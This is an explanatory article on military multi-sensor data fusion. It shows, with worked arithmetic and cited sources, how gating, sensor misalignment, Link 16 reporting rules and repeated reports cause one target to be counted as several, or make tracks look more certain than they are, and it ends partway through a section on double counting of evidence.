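# Counting one target as several threats: errors in military multi-sensor data fusion

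## How sensor reports become one picture, and how the count can go wrong

Multi-sensor data fusion combines reports from several sensors or units into one set of tracks. A track is a system's running record of one supposed object, with a number, position, velocity and usually an identity such as "friend" or "hostile". The air picture is the set of tracks shown on an operator's screen or sent to a weapon system.

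Armed forces fuse data because no single sensor covers enough. Hills and the curve of the earth block radar, cameras need clear air, and a radar built to follow ballistic missiles may miss a small drone. To combine sensors, the US Army uses IBCS, a command system that *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) describes as linking sensors and weapons across domains. Several linked sensors will report the same aircraft, and software has to recognize that their reports refer to one object. When it fails, one aircraft appears as two or three tracks. Operators who want to know the size of a raid have only these tracks to count.

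### From echo to symbol

Take one aircraft, two radars some way apart, and a data link between the units that own them.

Radar A sends out a pulse and the aircraft reflects a little of it. The receiver picks up that echo along with noise and reflections from rain, birds and hillsides. Software records a detection wherever the signal is stronger than a set threshold. Each detection has a range, a bearing, a time and sometimes a height. Engineers set the threshold as a compromise, because a lower one catches more faint targets, such as small drones, but also lets in more noise.

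A track requires more than one detection. If the antenna turns once every ten seconds and the aircraft flies at 250 metres a second, the aircraft moves 2.5 kilometres between looks, and the software has to decide whether the new detection comes from the same object. Deciding whether two reports, or two tracks, come from the same object is called association. Tracking software typically predicts where the object should be by now and sets a gate around the prediction. The gate is the statistical distance within which the software accepts two reports as possibly the same object. The distance is statistical because it is measured in units of the expected error, so a miss of 500 metres is ordinary for a sensor with a typical error of 400 metres but very large for one with a typical error of 20 metres. A detection inside the gate updates the track, while one outside every gate may start a new track,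 usually after a few more detections have followed it.

Identity comes from separate sources, mainly IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question and answer that marks friendly aircraft. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the aircraft may be civilian or its transponder may have failed.

Radar A's unit then shares its track over Link 16, a data link that US and allied forces use. Northrop Grumman's guidebook *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* explains the procedure. The network divides each second into 128 time slots, planners assign each unit its slots in advance, and the unit fills them with messages in fixed formats. Message type J3.2 carries an air track. Radar B's unit therefore receives A's estimate of where the aircraft is, with a track number, but not the radar echoes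 on which A based the estimate.

Radar B has meanwhile produced its own track of the same aircraft. The computer at B now has a local track and a remote one, and must run association again to compare them. The operator sees one symbol if the tracks match, but two symbols with separate numbers, moving together, if they don't. The cause of a mismatch may be a registration error, a constant offset between sensors caused by wrong position, alignment or clock.

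Link 16 has standing messages for handling duplicate tracks and identity conflicts. According to *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*, J7.2 resolves a "dual designation" by naming one track to keep and another to drop. J7.7 instead marks two or more track numbers as belonging to the same contact, a connection that a unit can later withdraw. Units use J7.0 to report disagreements about identity, among other things.

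### Where machine learning enters

That chain can work without machine learning. The threshold, the prediction and the gate can all be formulas with settings that engineers choose, and the Link 16 messages follow fixed rules. But trained models are now used in the chain for detection, classification, association and threat ranking.

Imagery is the clearest case of detection and classification. The US Army's C5ISR Center, a research and development centre for sensors and communications, trains models on pictures of relevant targets so that drones can pick out hidden or camouflaged ones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the centre has tested the resulting tool with an operational unit and plans a live flight test.

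A trained model would affect the count most directly at the association step, and much of the discussion of this comes from sellers. Henrik Sommer of the software firm Systematic told Defence Industry Europe that duplicated tracks leave commanders with a cluttered and confused picture unless someone identifies and merges them. His company sells a product that merges them automatically and says AI has a role in it. Picogrid, another supplier, connected sensors from five makers at a US Army training rotation in California. By the company's account, summarised in *Integrated counter-UAS defense demonstrated at U.S. Army exercise* (Daigle, 2026), its software layer allowed units to fuse and correlate the drone detections. The data then went into FAAD-C2, the Army's command system for short-range air defence, so the output of one fusion system became the input of another. The correlation described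 could have been done without a trained model.

Threat ranking comes last. Northrop Grumman has built an AI add-on for FAAD-C2 that analyses the threat from incoming sensor data and recommends a weapon for each target. A company spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2024) that the add-on produces an engagement plan in under a quarter of a second. *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks* (Taşdemir and Atan, 2026) also proposes a neural network for threat assessment and target assignment, though this is research and not a fielded system. A ranking step works from the tracks it receives, so it ranks any duplicate left by an earlier step as an additional target.

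Some products are labelled as AI as a whole. The US Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $20 billion for common counter-drone command and control. *Anduril Nabs $20 Billion Army Award For Enterprise-Wide Counter-Drone Solutions*, in Defense Daily, quotes an announcement that calls the firm's Lattice software "AI-enabled". Vincent (2026) reports in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* that Lattice was also the new element in a US Northern Command counter-drone exercise in September 2026. The label doesn't specify which step a trained model performs. This matters for the count because a classifier that mistakes a bird for a drone produces a different error from an association step that fails to join two tracks.

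### Four errors

Any of these can put a misleading picture in front of an operator:

| Error | In the air | On the screen | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate track: an additional track for an object that already has one | one aircraft | two tracks | one too many |
| Spurious track: a track that corresponds to no object | nothing | one track | one too many |
| Wrong identity | one friendly aircraft | one track marked hostile | total right, number of hostiles wrong |
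| Merged objects | two missiles | one track | one too few |

People often call all of the first three errors "false targets", which hides what went wrong. A crew may fire at a duplicate, which is a second record of a real object, or at a spurious track, which has no object behind it. A track with the wrong identity may have the correct position and speed, so the crew hits the object it aimed at, but that object is not what the crew thought it was.

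Merging is the reverse of duplication. It happens because a radar cannot separate two objects that are close together in both range and angle. For a plain one-microsecond pulse, "close" means within about 150 metres in range. For a one-degree beam, it means within about 1.7 kilometres sideways at a distance of 100 kilometres. Two missiles within both limits can return what looks like a single echo, so the software gets one detection and keeps one track.

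One example comes from a 2025 night attack on Ukraine that, according to President Zelensky, involved 500 strike drones and more than 40 missiles. Monitoring channels reported one missile and later corrected the report to two. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, carried an explanation from Gennadiy Khazan, head of an association of pilots and aircraft owners. He said that the missiles had flown very close together and that the radar had "most likely" shown one mark at certain moments, then two when they drew apart. This is an aviation expert's plausible but hedged explanation, not an official finding.

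In this case, one symbol on the screen became two. An operator would see the same change if the software had wrongly split the track of a single missile. Telling whether the new count is correct takes further evidence, such as a second radar with finer resolution or a few more minutes of flight.

Operators sometimes deliberately combine several aircraft flying together into one formation track. A data field called track strength gives the number of aircraft, so one symbol with a strength of four correctly represents four fighters. Errors occur when the strength is wrong, or when another unit tracks the same four aircraft individually and the screen shows the formation track as well as the four individual tracks.

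### Putting numbers on the picture

A standard set of measures comes from the US effort to build a Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP), meaning one consistent set of tracks for all the services. Engineers from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps worked out the definitions in the SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003). Analysts apply them after the event, by comparing the recorded tracks with the known positions of the objects. A track that meets a fixed condition for belonging to some object is an assigned track. At a given moment, for a given unit:

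- Completeness: C = tracked objects / all objects
- Ambiguity: A = assigned tracks / tracked objects
- Spurious share: S = (all tracks − assigned tracks) / all tracks

Ambiguity is the average number of tracks per tracked object, and a perfect score is 1. If the unit's own system has already joined two tracks, they do not count as duplicates.

Suppose ten aircraft are in the area. The unit holds 13 tracks on nine of them, none on the tenth, and two tracks that correspond to no aircraft. Completeness is 9/10, or 90%. Ambiguity is 13/9, or 1.44. The spurious share is 2/15, or 13%. The operator sees 15 objects on the screen when only ten aircraft are present, and one of those aircraft is missing from the screen.

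By these definitions, the number of tracks on the screen divided by the number of real objects equals C × A / (1 − S), which is 1.5 in the example. A correct total is weak evidence that the picture is accurate. Ten symbols for ten aircraft could mean that six aircraft have nine tracks between them, one track is spurious, and four aircraft have no track (C = 60%, A = 1.5, S = 10%).

The average also doesn't show how the duplicate tracks are distributed among the aircraft. Thirteen tracks on nine aircraft give an ambiguity of 1.44 however they are distributed. Four aircraft could have two tracks each and the rest one, which most operators would probably find untidy. Or one aircraft could have five tracks and the rest one each, which looks like an attacking formation.

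Whether a track counts as a duplicate or as spurious depends on the rule for assigning tracks to targets, which the task force left to a companion report. If a second track lies five kilometres from the aircraft that caused it, it is a duplicate under a loose rule and raises A, but under a strict rule it is spurious and raises S. Anyone comparing figures from two exercises needs to know that both used the same rule.

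The metrics barely show that two missiles have been merged into one track. Under the strict reading of "one track per object" that prevailed in 2001, only one of the two missiles has a track, so completeness falls and ambiguity stays at 1. The task force planned to relax this rule for formation tracks by letting a track of strength *n* match up to *n* objects.

Identity is scored separately. Each tracked object is classed as correct, incorrect, not identified, or ambiguous. An object is ambiguous if at least one of its tracks has the right identity and at least one has the wrong identity, which can only happen when it has duplicate tracks. For example, if a friendly aircraft has one track marked "friend" and another marked "hostile", a counting error has led to an identity error. Because the scores cover only tracked objects, a spurious track marked "hostile" does not affect them. A unit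 could therefore report 100% correct identification while its screen showed a hostile object that did not exist.

A system can also overcount over time. If it loses an aircraft and picks it up again under a new track number, the screen shows the right number of aircraft at every moment, but a log of the evening lists two aircraft instead of one. The task force scored this separately, as the rate at which track numbers change.

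The spurious share is especially hard to measure in live exercises. Analysts must know about every object in the area to call a track spurious, and airliners unrelated to the exercise fly through it. The task force conceded that analysts cannot always tell a track on such an aircraft from a track that matches no real object.

None of the measures captures how confident anyone is in a track. A correctly counted track can still be given too much confidence if a unit receives its own report back through a third party and treats it as independent confirmation. This is double counting of evidence, which means using the same information more than once as if each use were new. It produces false corroboration, which is apparent agreement between sources that share data or a cause of error.

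### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory shows which conditions produce which error, and often how large the error must be, but not how common those conditions are in service. In benchmarks and simulations, researchers know the true targets and can count every duplicate, but they also choose the scenarios, which may be easier than a real battle. Field exercises and official tests measure error rates for real equipment and crews, but they involve few runs and usually have an incomplete record of what was in the air.

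Case reports of shootdowns and false alarms prove that an error happened and can trace what people did next. They cannot show how often such errors occur, because investigators look into cases where something has gone badly wrong, not those where an operator simply deletes a duplicate. Experiments on people can isolate a cause such as automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, but the participants may be students doing a simplified task rather than air-defence crews. Models of automated response can trace how an inflated count leads to missiles fired or warnings issued, but their accuracy depends on the firing rules and error rates that the modellers put in.

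## Theory: why one object is split into several tracks

Two radars following the same aircraft almost never agree exactly on where it is. The software that compares their tracks needs a rule for how much disagreement to accept before it treats the tracks as two aircraft. The usual rule depends on a few stated assumptions about sensor error, and fairly simple arithmetic shows how the count changes if one of them is wrong.

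### The association test

Let x₁ be the position in radar 1's track and x₂ the position in radar 2's track, on the same map grid and at the same instant. Each is the true position plus an error. If both tracks belong to one aircraft, the true position cancels and x₁ − x₂ is the difference between the two errors. This difference averages zero if neither radar has a constant offset. Its covariance matrix S describes how widely it scatters. The diagonal of S holds the variance (the squared standard deviation) along each axis, and the other entries show whether errors along one axis tend to accompany errors along the other.

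The software then computes

d² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x₁ − x₂)

which is the squared distance between the tracks in units of expected error. If the errors have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, d² for a true pair follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. On a flat map, with two dimensions, the chance that d² exceeds a value t is e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 9.21 admits 99% of true pairs. Below the threshold the software treats the two tracks as one object. Above it, two symbols stay on the screen.

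If each radar's error has a standard deviation of 50 m along each axis, its variance is 2,500 m² per axis. The variances of independent errors add, so S is 5,000 m² per axis. The gate is a circle of radius √(9.21 × 5,000), or about 215 m.

Even when everything works as intended, this test splits 1% of true pairs, and the chance of a duplicate grows as more radars overlap. *Tactical Forward Area Surveillance and Control Internetting Study* (Deley and Ballantine, 1978) analysed a proposed US Air Force network of mobile radars about 30 km apart, in which as many as 25 radars could detect one aircraft. If software compared one radar's track with each of the other 24, and the comparisons were independent (they would not be entirely), the chance of at least one duplicate would be 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%.

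*Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) describes the trade-off in setting the threshold, drawing on the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's experience designing sensor networks for the US Navy. Strict criteria produce duplicates, which Bath calls dual tracks, while loose criteria produce swaps, in which two tracks exchange their streams of detections and the label "friend" ends up on the hostile aircraft. Bath considers duplicates less serious because a swap can send a missile at a friendly aircraft. A designer who agrees has a good reason to accept some duplicates rather than raise the threshold.

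Real gates are also rarely circular. Bath notes that engineers can easily build a radar that measures range to within 20 feet, about 6 m, but that no antenna small enough for a ship or aircraft can match this accuracy in angle at microwave frequencies. Two such radars looking from nearly the same direction might each have an error of 6 m in range and 175 m sideways (0.1° at 100 km). If their tracks disagree by 50 m in range, d² is about 35 and the software splits the aircraft in two. With the same disagreement sideways, d² is about 0.04 and the software treats the tracks as one aircraft.

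*Statistical correlation distance for platform-to-platform radar integration*, a report on combining radars at separate sites, derived a more general distance than the simple test uses and found it quite complicated. It reduced to the simple form only when the measurements were unbiased, there was no bias between the radars, and manoeuvres did not disturb the predicted position. These conditions are hard to meet when radars on trucks and ships are following fighter aircraft.

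### Errors that both trackers share

Adding the two variances assumes that the errors in the two tracks are independent, but they usually aren't, even when the radars operate separately. A tracking filter, which smooths detections into a track, assumes roughly straight flight and allows for some unpredictable motion, called process noise. When the aircraft turns left, both filters lag to the right. Oussalah, Messaoudi and Ouldali explain in *Track-To-Track Measurement* that the track estimates can be correlated even when the measurement errors are independent, because both estimates contain the same process noise.

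The full expression is

S = P₁ + P₂ − P₁₂ − P₁₂ᵀ

where P₁ and P₂ are the covariances of the two tracks and P₁₂ is the cross-covariance, which measures how far their errors move together. According to Bar-Shalom (1981), in *On the track-to-track correlation problem*, earlier work had assumed uncorrelated estimates. His test included the missing term.

Ignoring the correlation normally makes duplicates less likely. If the errors of the two tracks tend to be in the same direction, they partly cancel in the subtraction, and the tracks of one aircraft lie closer together than P₁ + P₂ suggests. With a correlation of 0.3 in the example, P₁₂ is 750 m² per axis and the correct S is 3,500 m², which gives a 99% gate with a radius of about 180 m. Software that ignores the correlation uses 215 m, so it splits only 0.14% of true pairs instead of 1% but is more likely to merge neighbouring aircraft.

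This holds only when the tracks' errors are positively correlated. *Effect of cross-correlation on track-to-track fusion* (Saha, 1994) derives conditions for the cross-covariance matrix to be positive definite, roughly the matrix version of a positive number. If the errors are negatively correlated, the true S exceeds P₁ + P₂, and leaving out the cross-covariance does cause splits. Overestimating a positive correlation also causes splits, because it makes the gate too small.

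The cross-covariance is hard to calculate when two trackers model motion differently. For example, a radar tracker may use position and velocity, while an infrared tracker may use angles. In *Asynchronous and Heterogeneous Track-to-Track Fusion with Mapped Process Noise and Cross-Covariance* (2020), published 39 years after Bar-Shalom's test, Yang, Bar-Shalom and Willett derived the cross-covariance for such trackers and wrote that it did not seem to have been published before.

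### Offsets that do not average out

A registration error distorts the count far more than a missing cross-covariance does. ICAO's *Guidance Material on Issues to Be Considered in ATC Multi-Sensor Fusion Processing* (2008), written for civil air traffic control, traces radar bias mainly to the manual work of aligning the antenna's north mark and surveying the site, and adds that "significant errors are not unknown".

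Suppose radar 2 is misaligned by 0.2°. At 100 km, that shifts each of its tracks sideways by 100,000 × tan 0.2°, or about 349 m. This offset alone adds 349²/5,000 ≈ 24 to d², well above the threshold of 9.2. Random error occasionally brings the two tracks close enough to pass, but in about 98% of comparisons the system treats the aircraft as two.

| Cause of the offset | Offset | d² from the offset alone | True pairs split |
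|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0 | 1% |
| 0.05° misalignment at 100 km | 87 m | 1.5 | 6% |
| 0.1° misalignment at 100 km | 175 m | 6.1 | 35% |
| 1-second clock error at 250 m/s | 250 m | 12.5 | 74% |
| 0.2° misalignment at 100 km | 349 m | 24 | 98% |

A split caused by random error often disappears at a later comparison, when the errors have changed, but one caused by misalignment recurs with every sweep of the antenna. Misalignment also affects every aircraft in that part of the sky, so ten aircraft can appear as nearly twenty tracks.

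Better tracking makes this worse. If longer smoothing or a better radar reduces the standard deviation from 50 m to 25 m on both sides, the gate shrinks to a radius of 107 m. A misalignment of 0.1° then splits 98% of true pairs, up from 35%. An army that buys more precise radars but keeps its old survey methods should expect more duplicates.

Clock errors follow a different pattern, since the offset is the object's speed multiplied by the time error. A one-second error displaces a drone at 30 m/s by 30 m along its flight path, which is well inside the gate, but it displaces a jet at 250 m/s by 250 m and a missile at 2 km/s by 2 km. One faulty clock can therefore create duplicate tracks for fast objects while slow ones still appear normal.

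Missing altitude data causes a similar displacement. Radar measures slant range, the straight-line distance to the aircraft, and ICAO warns that converting it to a map position without accurate altitude creates uncertainty. An aircraft at an altitude of 10 km and a slant range of 100 km is over a point 99.5 km away. Software that assumes the aircraft is at ground level plots it 500 m too far from the radar. For a radar on another side of the aircraft, the error would be in a different direction.

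Widening the gate would accept more true pairs, but it would also make it easier to confuse separate aircraft. To accept 99% of true pairs despite a 349 m offset, the radius would have to grow from 215 m to about 520 m. If two correctly aligned radars track two aircraft flying 500 m apart, the wider gate accepts radar 1's track of one aircraft and radar 2's track of the other as a possible pair about 58% of the time, while the narrower gate almost never does.

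The offset can also match the spacing between aircraft in a formation. If two aircraft fly 349 m apart, side by side as seen from the misaligned radar, radar 2's track of the left-hand aircraft coincides with radar 1's track of the right-hand one, and the software merges the two tracks. The other two tracks are 698 m apart and stay separate. The operator sees three symbols for two aircraft, and the middle symbol mixes data from both.

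### Old data, turns and missing error estimates

The test compares positions at one instant, but the reports arrive at different times. Software has to project the older position forward, usually along a straight line. If the aircraft has turned in the meantime, the predicted position will be wrong.

In a typical case described by Bath, a radar measures every two seconds, but the network can send each track only every 12 seconds, so a receiving unit may have to predict up to 14 seconds ahead instead of two. If an aircraft flying at 250 m/s begins a 2 g turn just after a report, straight-line prediction is wrong by about 40 m after two seconds and by about 1.9 km after 14. Designers can allow for such turns when they set the region of uncertainty. Bath's 99% region combines 2.6 standard deviations of random error with a lag for the hardest turn the target might make. In his calculations, the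 longer delay makes the region about three times as large for measurements accurate to 1,200 feet and five times as large for measurements accurate to 30 feet. The allowance keeps a turning target from being split into several tracks, but it also applies throughout the straight flight before the turn, when it can cause separate targets to be merged.

Lost messages have the same effect as slow ones. Bath found that the region grows sharply once a network loses more than about 1% of its messages, and he judged that many military networks in 2002 lost more than that.

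A turn can also cause the tracker to drop a track and start another under a new number. In *COTS Fusion Tracker Evaluation*, Gertz and Kaminsky (2002) tested four commercial fusion trackers for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using recorded traffic and simulations with 200 aircraft. The trackers dropped a significant number of tracks in turns when they used an older radar data format, but almost none when they used the more accurate data from newer radars. The basic simulation used turns of only three degrees per second, so combat aircraft turning more sharply would presumably be harder to track. Deley and Ballantine calculated that aircraft turning at 5 to 10 g require a measurement every one to three seconds.

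All this assumes that the receiving computer has S, which it often doesn't. Bath counts 27 further numbers to fully describe the error in a track with six position and velocity values, so a complete report has 33. Link 16 and the older Link 11 instead send the track with one coarse quality index. Thomas and Turpen (2013), in *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms*, describe the same problem on tactical aircraft, where older sensors frequently send an incomplete covariance or none.

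The computer then has to guess each radar's standard deviation. Suppose it assumes 32 m when the true value is 50 m. It uses 2,000 m² for S instead of 5,000 m², and a gate of 136 m instead of 215 m. About 16% of true pairs fail the test, although both radars are working as designed and have no offset.

Identity can settle some of these cases. Many civil aircraft broadcast a unique 24-bit address, which ICAO recommends as a very strong basis for association. Objects seen only by ordinary radar echo can be compared only by position. Hostile aircraft are unlikely to broadcast an address, so the weaknesses of the position test matter most for the tracks that air defenders care about.

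Conflicting identities can also block a correct match. *Network Models Within ACES* (McDonald, Gassler and Holub, 2002) describes a Link 16 procedure in which a unit whose track matches a remote one checks for conflicting identity or category before deciding which report to keep. If one track is labelled "friend" and the other "hostile", a person or a rule must resolve the conflict first. This caution is sensible because a mistaken merge could label an attacker as friendly. Until the conflict is resolved, however, a single aircraft may appear as a friend and an enemy in about the same place.

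### Two units reporting on one data link

Link 16 allows only one unit at a time to report each object, a rule that should prevent duplicates. McDonald and colleagues reproduced the rule in ACES, a simulation of several units coordinating their weapons, because earlier studies had assumed a perfect picture with exactly one track per object.

Each unit compares its local tracks with those it receives. When a local track matches a remote one, the unit compares their track quality, a whole number from 0 to 15 calculated from the estimated errors in position and velocity. For aircraft, a unit takes over reporting only if its quality is at least 2 higher than the reported value, which stops two similar radars from repeatedly taking the track from each other. For ballistic missiles and other space tracks, a lead of 1 is enough. The new reporter keeps the old track number. If two units hold the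 track at equal quality, the one with the higher unit number reports it.

If a unit's local track matches nothing on the network, the unit must assume that it has found a new object, give it a number and start reporting it. The scheme therefore depends on the association test. If unit A reports an aircraft correctly but unit B has the 0.2° misalignment, B's computer rejects the match and reports a second aircraft. Both units have followed the rules, but every other unit on the network receives two tracks for the same aircraft.

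When units A and B both report the same aircraft, a third unit, C, cannot easily remove the duplicate. In the ACES version of the rules, each local track may match only one remote track. C can match its own good track to A's report or to B's, and the other report stays on C's screen as an additional aircraft. Units also use different association algorithms on Link 16, so C may see a duplicate that a fourth unit, D, does not.

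ACES also models a network in which units combine their tracks into composite ones, similar to the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability. Every unit in this network runs the same algorithm and compares all composite tracks every few seconds to remove duplicates. This should keep the units consistent with one another, but it does not correct an offset, because identical software given the same displaced data will make the same mistake in every unit.

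Matching can also fail when ships pass tracks between Link 11 and Link 16. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a US military manual, requires units on both links to compare forwarded tracks with their own to avoid redundant ones. But Link 11 grades track quality from 0 to 7, and on ships with the older combat software, translation from Link 16 lost some positional accuracy. According to the manual, Patriot batteries at the time tracked every radar return in their search volume, and their crews could not associate tracks by hand.

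Sometimes the duplicate is just a copy of the message. Bradley, in *Operation of Multiple Link 16 Terminals Connected to a Single Host*, considers command centres with several ground terminals, two or more of which may hear the same high-flying aircraft. The centre can keep the first copy, which is the most up to date, and discard any that arrive within a short time window. This is one of the few forms of the problem with a cheap and nearly complete solution, since the copies have identical content. (Treating copies as independent confirmation is a separate error with its own theory.)

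### Crossing lines of bearing

Some sensors, such as microphones and radio direction finders, measure direction but not distance. Jamming can limit a radar in the same way by hiding the range of the jamming aircraft. Each such sensor gives a line on the map, and the object should be where the lines from two sensors in different places cross.

With *n* objects, each sensor produces *n* lines, which can cross the other sensor's lines at up to n² points. Only *n* of these points correspond to real objects, so up to n² − n are false. Two drones can produce two false positions, five can produce 20, and ten can produce 90. There may be fewer because some lines point away from each other or cross beyond the sensors' range.

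For one object the formula gives 1² − 1 = 0, because the two bearing lines cross only once. Crossing bearings therefore cannot make a single aircraft look like several, although they can make a small raid look like a large one. The false positions are spurious tracks, since each combines the directions of two different real objects.

A third sensor removes many of the false intersections, because a real object must also lie on one of its lines. A more accurate sensor removes more. Suppose five drones occupy a 60° sector, and the third sensor accepts any intersection within 2° of a line. If the five 4° bands around its lines do not overlap, they cover 20° of the sector, so about a third of the 20 false intersections, six or seven, would survive by chance. Watching for longer also helps, because a false intersection's movement depends on two unrelated objects and often includes jumps or turns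 that no aircraft could make.

A lone object can still end up with a second track. If it flies near the line between the two sensors, their bearings cross at a very shallow angle, and a small error in direction causes a large error in position. If a radar is also tracking the object, the association test may then fail to match the radar track with the intersection.

### Correcting the sensors

Registration correction aims to remove the offset itself. The software finds aircraft that both sensors follow, preferably ones with an unmistakable identity, and records the differences between the two positions. It then estimates which combination of errors would explain those differences. An error in a sensor's north alignment displaces tracks sideways in proportion to range. A clock error displaces them along their heading in proportion to speed, and an error in a sensor's surveyed position moves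 every track by the same distance in the same direction. The software subtracts the estimated errors from new reports before running the association test.

In the running example, a single difference has a random error of about 71 m per axis. Averaging 100 independent differences reduces the error to about 7 m, easily small enough to reveal an offset of 349 m. In practice, this requires more data because successive positions from one track share much of their error. Separating the causes of the offset also requires data from aircraft at different ranges, speeds and headings.

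Gertz and Kaminsky tested whether trackers adjust to bias by playing the same biased data through each one twice, once at the start and once after an hour of dense traffic. Three of the four trackers adjusted over time. This is encouraging, but the trackers had many aircraft to learn from. An air-defence radar that has just moved to a new site may detect few aircraft that identify themselves, and its operators may need a reliable picture well before an hour has passed.

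Without identities, the software also faces a circular problem, because it needs the correct pairs to measure the offset and the offset to find the correct pairs. If aircraft fly in a line 349 m apart, the 0.2° misalignment puts nearly every radar 2 track on radar 1's track of the neighbouring aircraft. The software could then treat the radars as perfectly aligned and count the two leftover tracks at the ends as additional aircraft.

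Sharing individual detections instead of finished tracks avoids part of the problem, because all units can build one network track and compare new detections with it. Bath estimates that this can reduce swaps by a factor of ten or more when a slow airborne radar works with a faster one on the surface. But sharing detections is also more sensitive to bias. When engineers cannot keep offsets below the normal uncertainty and the radars rarely miss the target, he prefers to let each radar form its own track and compare the tracks afterwards. Deley and Ballantine had concluded that a 70-radar network could follow 1,000 aircraft with continuous, non-redundant tracks using quite modest links and computers, but they had not investigated registration, which seriously weakens their conclusion.

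### Choosing among many possible pairs

When several aircraft fly close together, testing one pair of tracks at a time can give inconsistent results. Global assignment evaluates all the pairs together. The software fills a table with the d² of every possible pair, adds a penalty for leaving a track without a partner, and selects the one-to-one matching with the lowest total.

If two aircraft are 300 m apart and radar 2 displaces both by 160 m in the direction from the first to the second, the correct pairs of tracks each have a d² of 5.1. Radar 1's track of the second aircraft and radar 2's track of the first are only 140 m apart, with a d² of 3.9. An algorithm that takes the closest pair first joins those two, leaves the other two unpaired because they are 460 m apart, and reports three aircraft. Global assignment chooses the matching with the lowest total. The wrong matching totals 3.9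 plus a penalty for two unmatched tracks, which comes to 13.1 if the penalty equals the gate threshold of 9.2. The correct matching totals 10.2, so the software chooses it and reports two aircraft.

At an offset of 200 m, the advantage disappears. The correct matching has a cost of 16.0 and the wrong one 11.2, so the algorithm picks the wrong one and reports three objects. Assignment resolves competing matches, but it calculates their costs from the same d² as the original test, which assumes no offset.

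Track lists from two sensors can be matched exactly and quickly, but nobody knows an efficient exact method for the general problem with three or more. Pairwise tests can also contradict each other, as when track A matches B and B matches C, but A and C are too far apart to match. *Multisensor Track-to-Track Association for Tracks with Dependent Errors* (Bar-Shalom and Chen, 2006) derives the exact likelihood for associating tracks from many sources at once, including their shared process noise. *Track Association Using Augmented State Estimates* (Chong and Mori) extends the comparison from a single moment to positions at several times, which helps to separate aircraft whose paths only briefly come together.

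Other algorithms avoid making one firm choice. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association*, dealt with one known target surrounded by unwanted echoes. Their method gives each detection in the gate a probability of belonging to the target, then updates the track with the average of the detections, weighted by those probabilities. If two equally precise detections have d² values of 1 and 4, the weights are about 82% and 18%, ignoring the possibility that neither came from the target. Joint probabilistic data association extends this to several tracks and calculates the weights so that no detection belongs wholly to two targets.

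The joint method makes tracks less likely to follow a stray echo, but it is poorly suited to correcting the count because the standard version assumes the number of targets is already known. If a duplicate already exists, the two tracks share the aircraft's detections and can both persist. When two real aircraft fly close together, the averaging may pull their tracks towards each other until they nearly coincide, so that two correct tracks look like a duplicate.

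Multiple hypothesis tracking postpones the decision, so a single bad measurement no longer settles it. The software keeps several complete explanations of the data, such as "one aircraft" and "two aircraft 200 m apart", and scores each as reports arrive. With the radars of the running example and no offset, one comparison favours the true explanation by a factor of roughly 50 (geometric mean), and two independent comparisons favour it by roughly 3,000. The software can then drop the less likely explanation.

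Keeping many possible explanations open takes a lot of computation. Twenty independent yes-or-no ambiguities allow about a million combined explanations, so every practical method of this kind discards most of them early and occasionally discards the right one. Thomas and Turpen name multiple hypothesis tracking and assignment over several time steps as the most successful methods for matching measurements to tracks. They describe applying such methods to finished tracks as daunting aboard tactical aircraft, where computing power is severely limited and the error data may be missing.

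Waiting for more data can also reinforce an error. An uncorrected offset of 200 m between two sensors makes one aircraft look like two flying 200 m apart, and the offset is the same in every report. A multiple hypothesis tracker that does not allow for bias will therefore assign the wrong explanation a higher probability the longer it waits.

Random-finite-set filters treat the number of objects and their positions as one unknown, and update the whole set with each batch of detections. A common version, the probability hypothesis density filter, does this without deciding which detection belongs to which track. It maintains a density over the map, and adding up the density in any area gives the expected number of objects there. If the total around one aircraft is 1.1, the filter estimates about one object, even if the density has two small peaks.

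That is attractive for estimating the size of a raid, but the basic version has drawbacks for air defence. Its count can fluctuate sharply after a missed detection, and it does not link current objects to those seen a minute earlier. Labelled versions carry identities forward but need more computation. The standard models also assume that each sensor gives at most one detection per object and that the errors have no constant offset. If two precise radars misaligned by 0.2° both detect one object, the density can settle into two peaks, each with a total near 1.

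## Theory: how repeated reports pass for independent confirmation

Even when the association test has worked and the screen shows one track for one suspected missile, the software can use a single report three times in judging whether the missile is real. This makes the track look more certain than it is. An operator has little chance of noticing the error because, unlike counting an object twice, it doesn't put an extra symbol on the screen.

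### The arithmetic of a repeated report

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. The odds of a missile after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if a missile is present than if it isn't. Suppose one in a hundred suspicious contacts is a missile, so the prior odds are 1:99, and a "missile" report has a likelihood ratio of 20.

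The first report raises the odds to 20:99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. If two more reports arrive and the software treats all three as independent, it multiplies the odds by 20 for each one and gets 8,000:99, or about 99%. That is correct if the reports are independent. If the second and third are copies of the first, the probability is still about 17%, because a copy arrives whether the original was true or false and so has a likelihood ratio of 1.

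| Reports received | Treated as independent | Correct if all are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 17% |
| 3 | 99% | 17% |

A crew that fires at about 99% confidence expects to be wrong about once in 80 engagements, but if the reports behind that figure are copies of a single report, it will be wrong about five times in six.

Double counting can also hide a real missile. Suppose three units have independent reports, but each sends only its conclusion, a 17% probability of a missile, instead of the report. A receiver that multiplies the three odds gets odds of (20/99)³, or a probability of 0.8%, because it counts the low prior odds three times. The correct probability is 99%. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014), which deals with beliefs spreading through social networks, marks the formula for this kind of multiplication as wrong.

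For two units, the correct rule is

combined odds = (odds at A × odds at B) / odds from what A and B share

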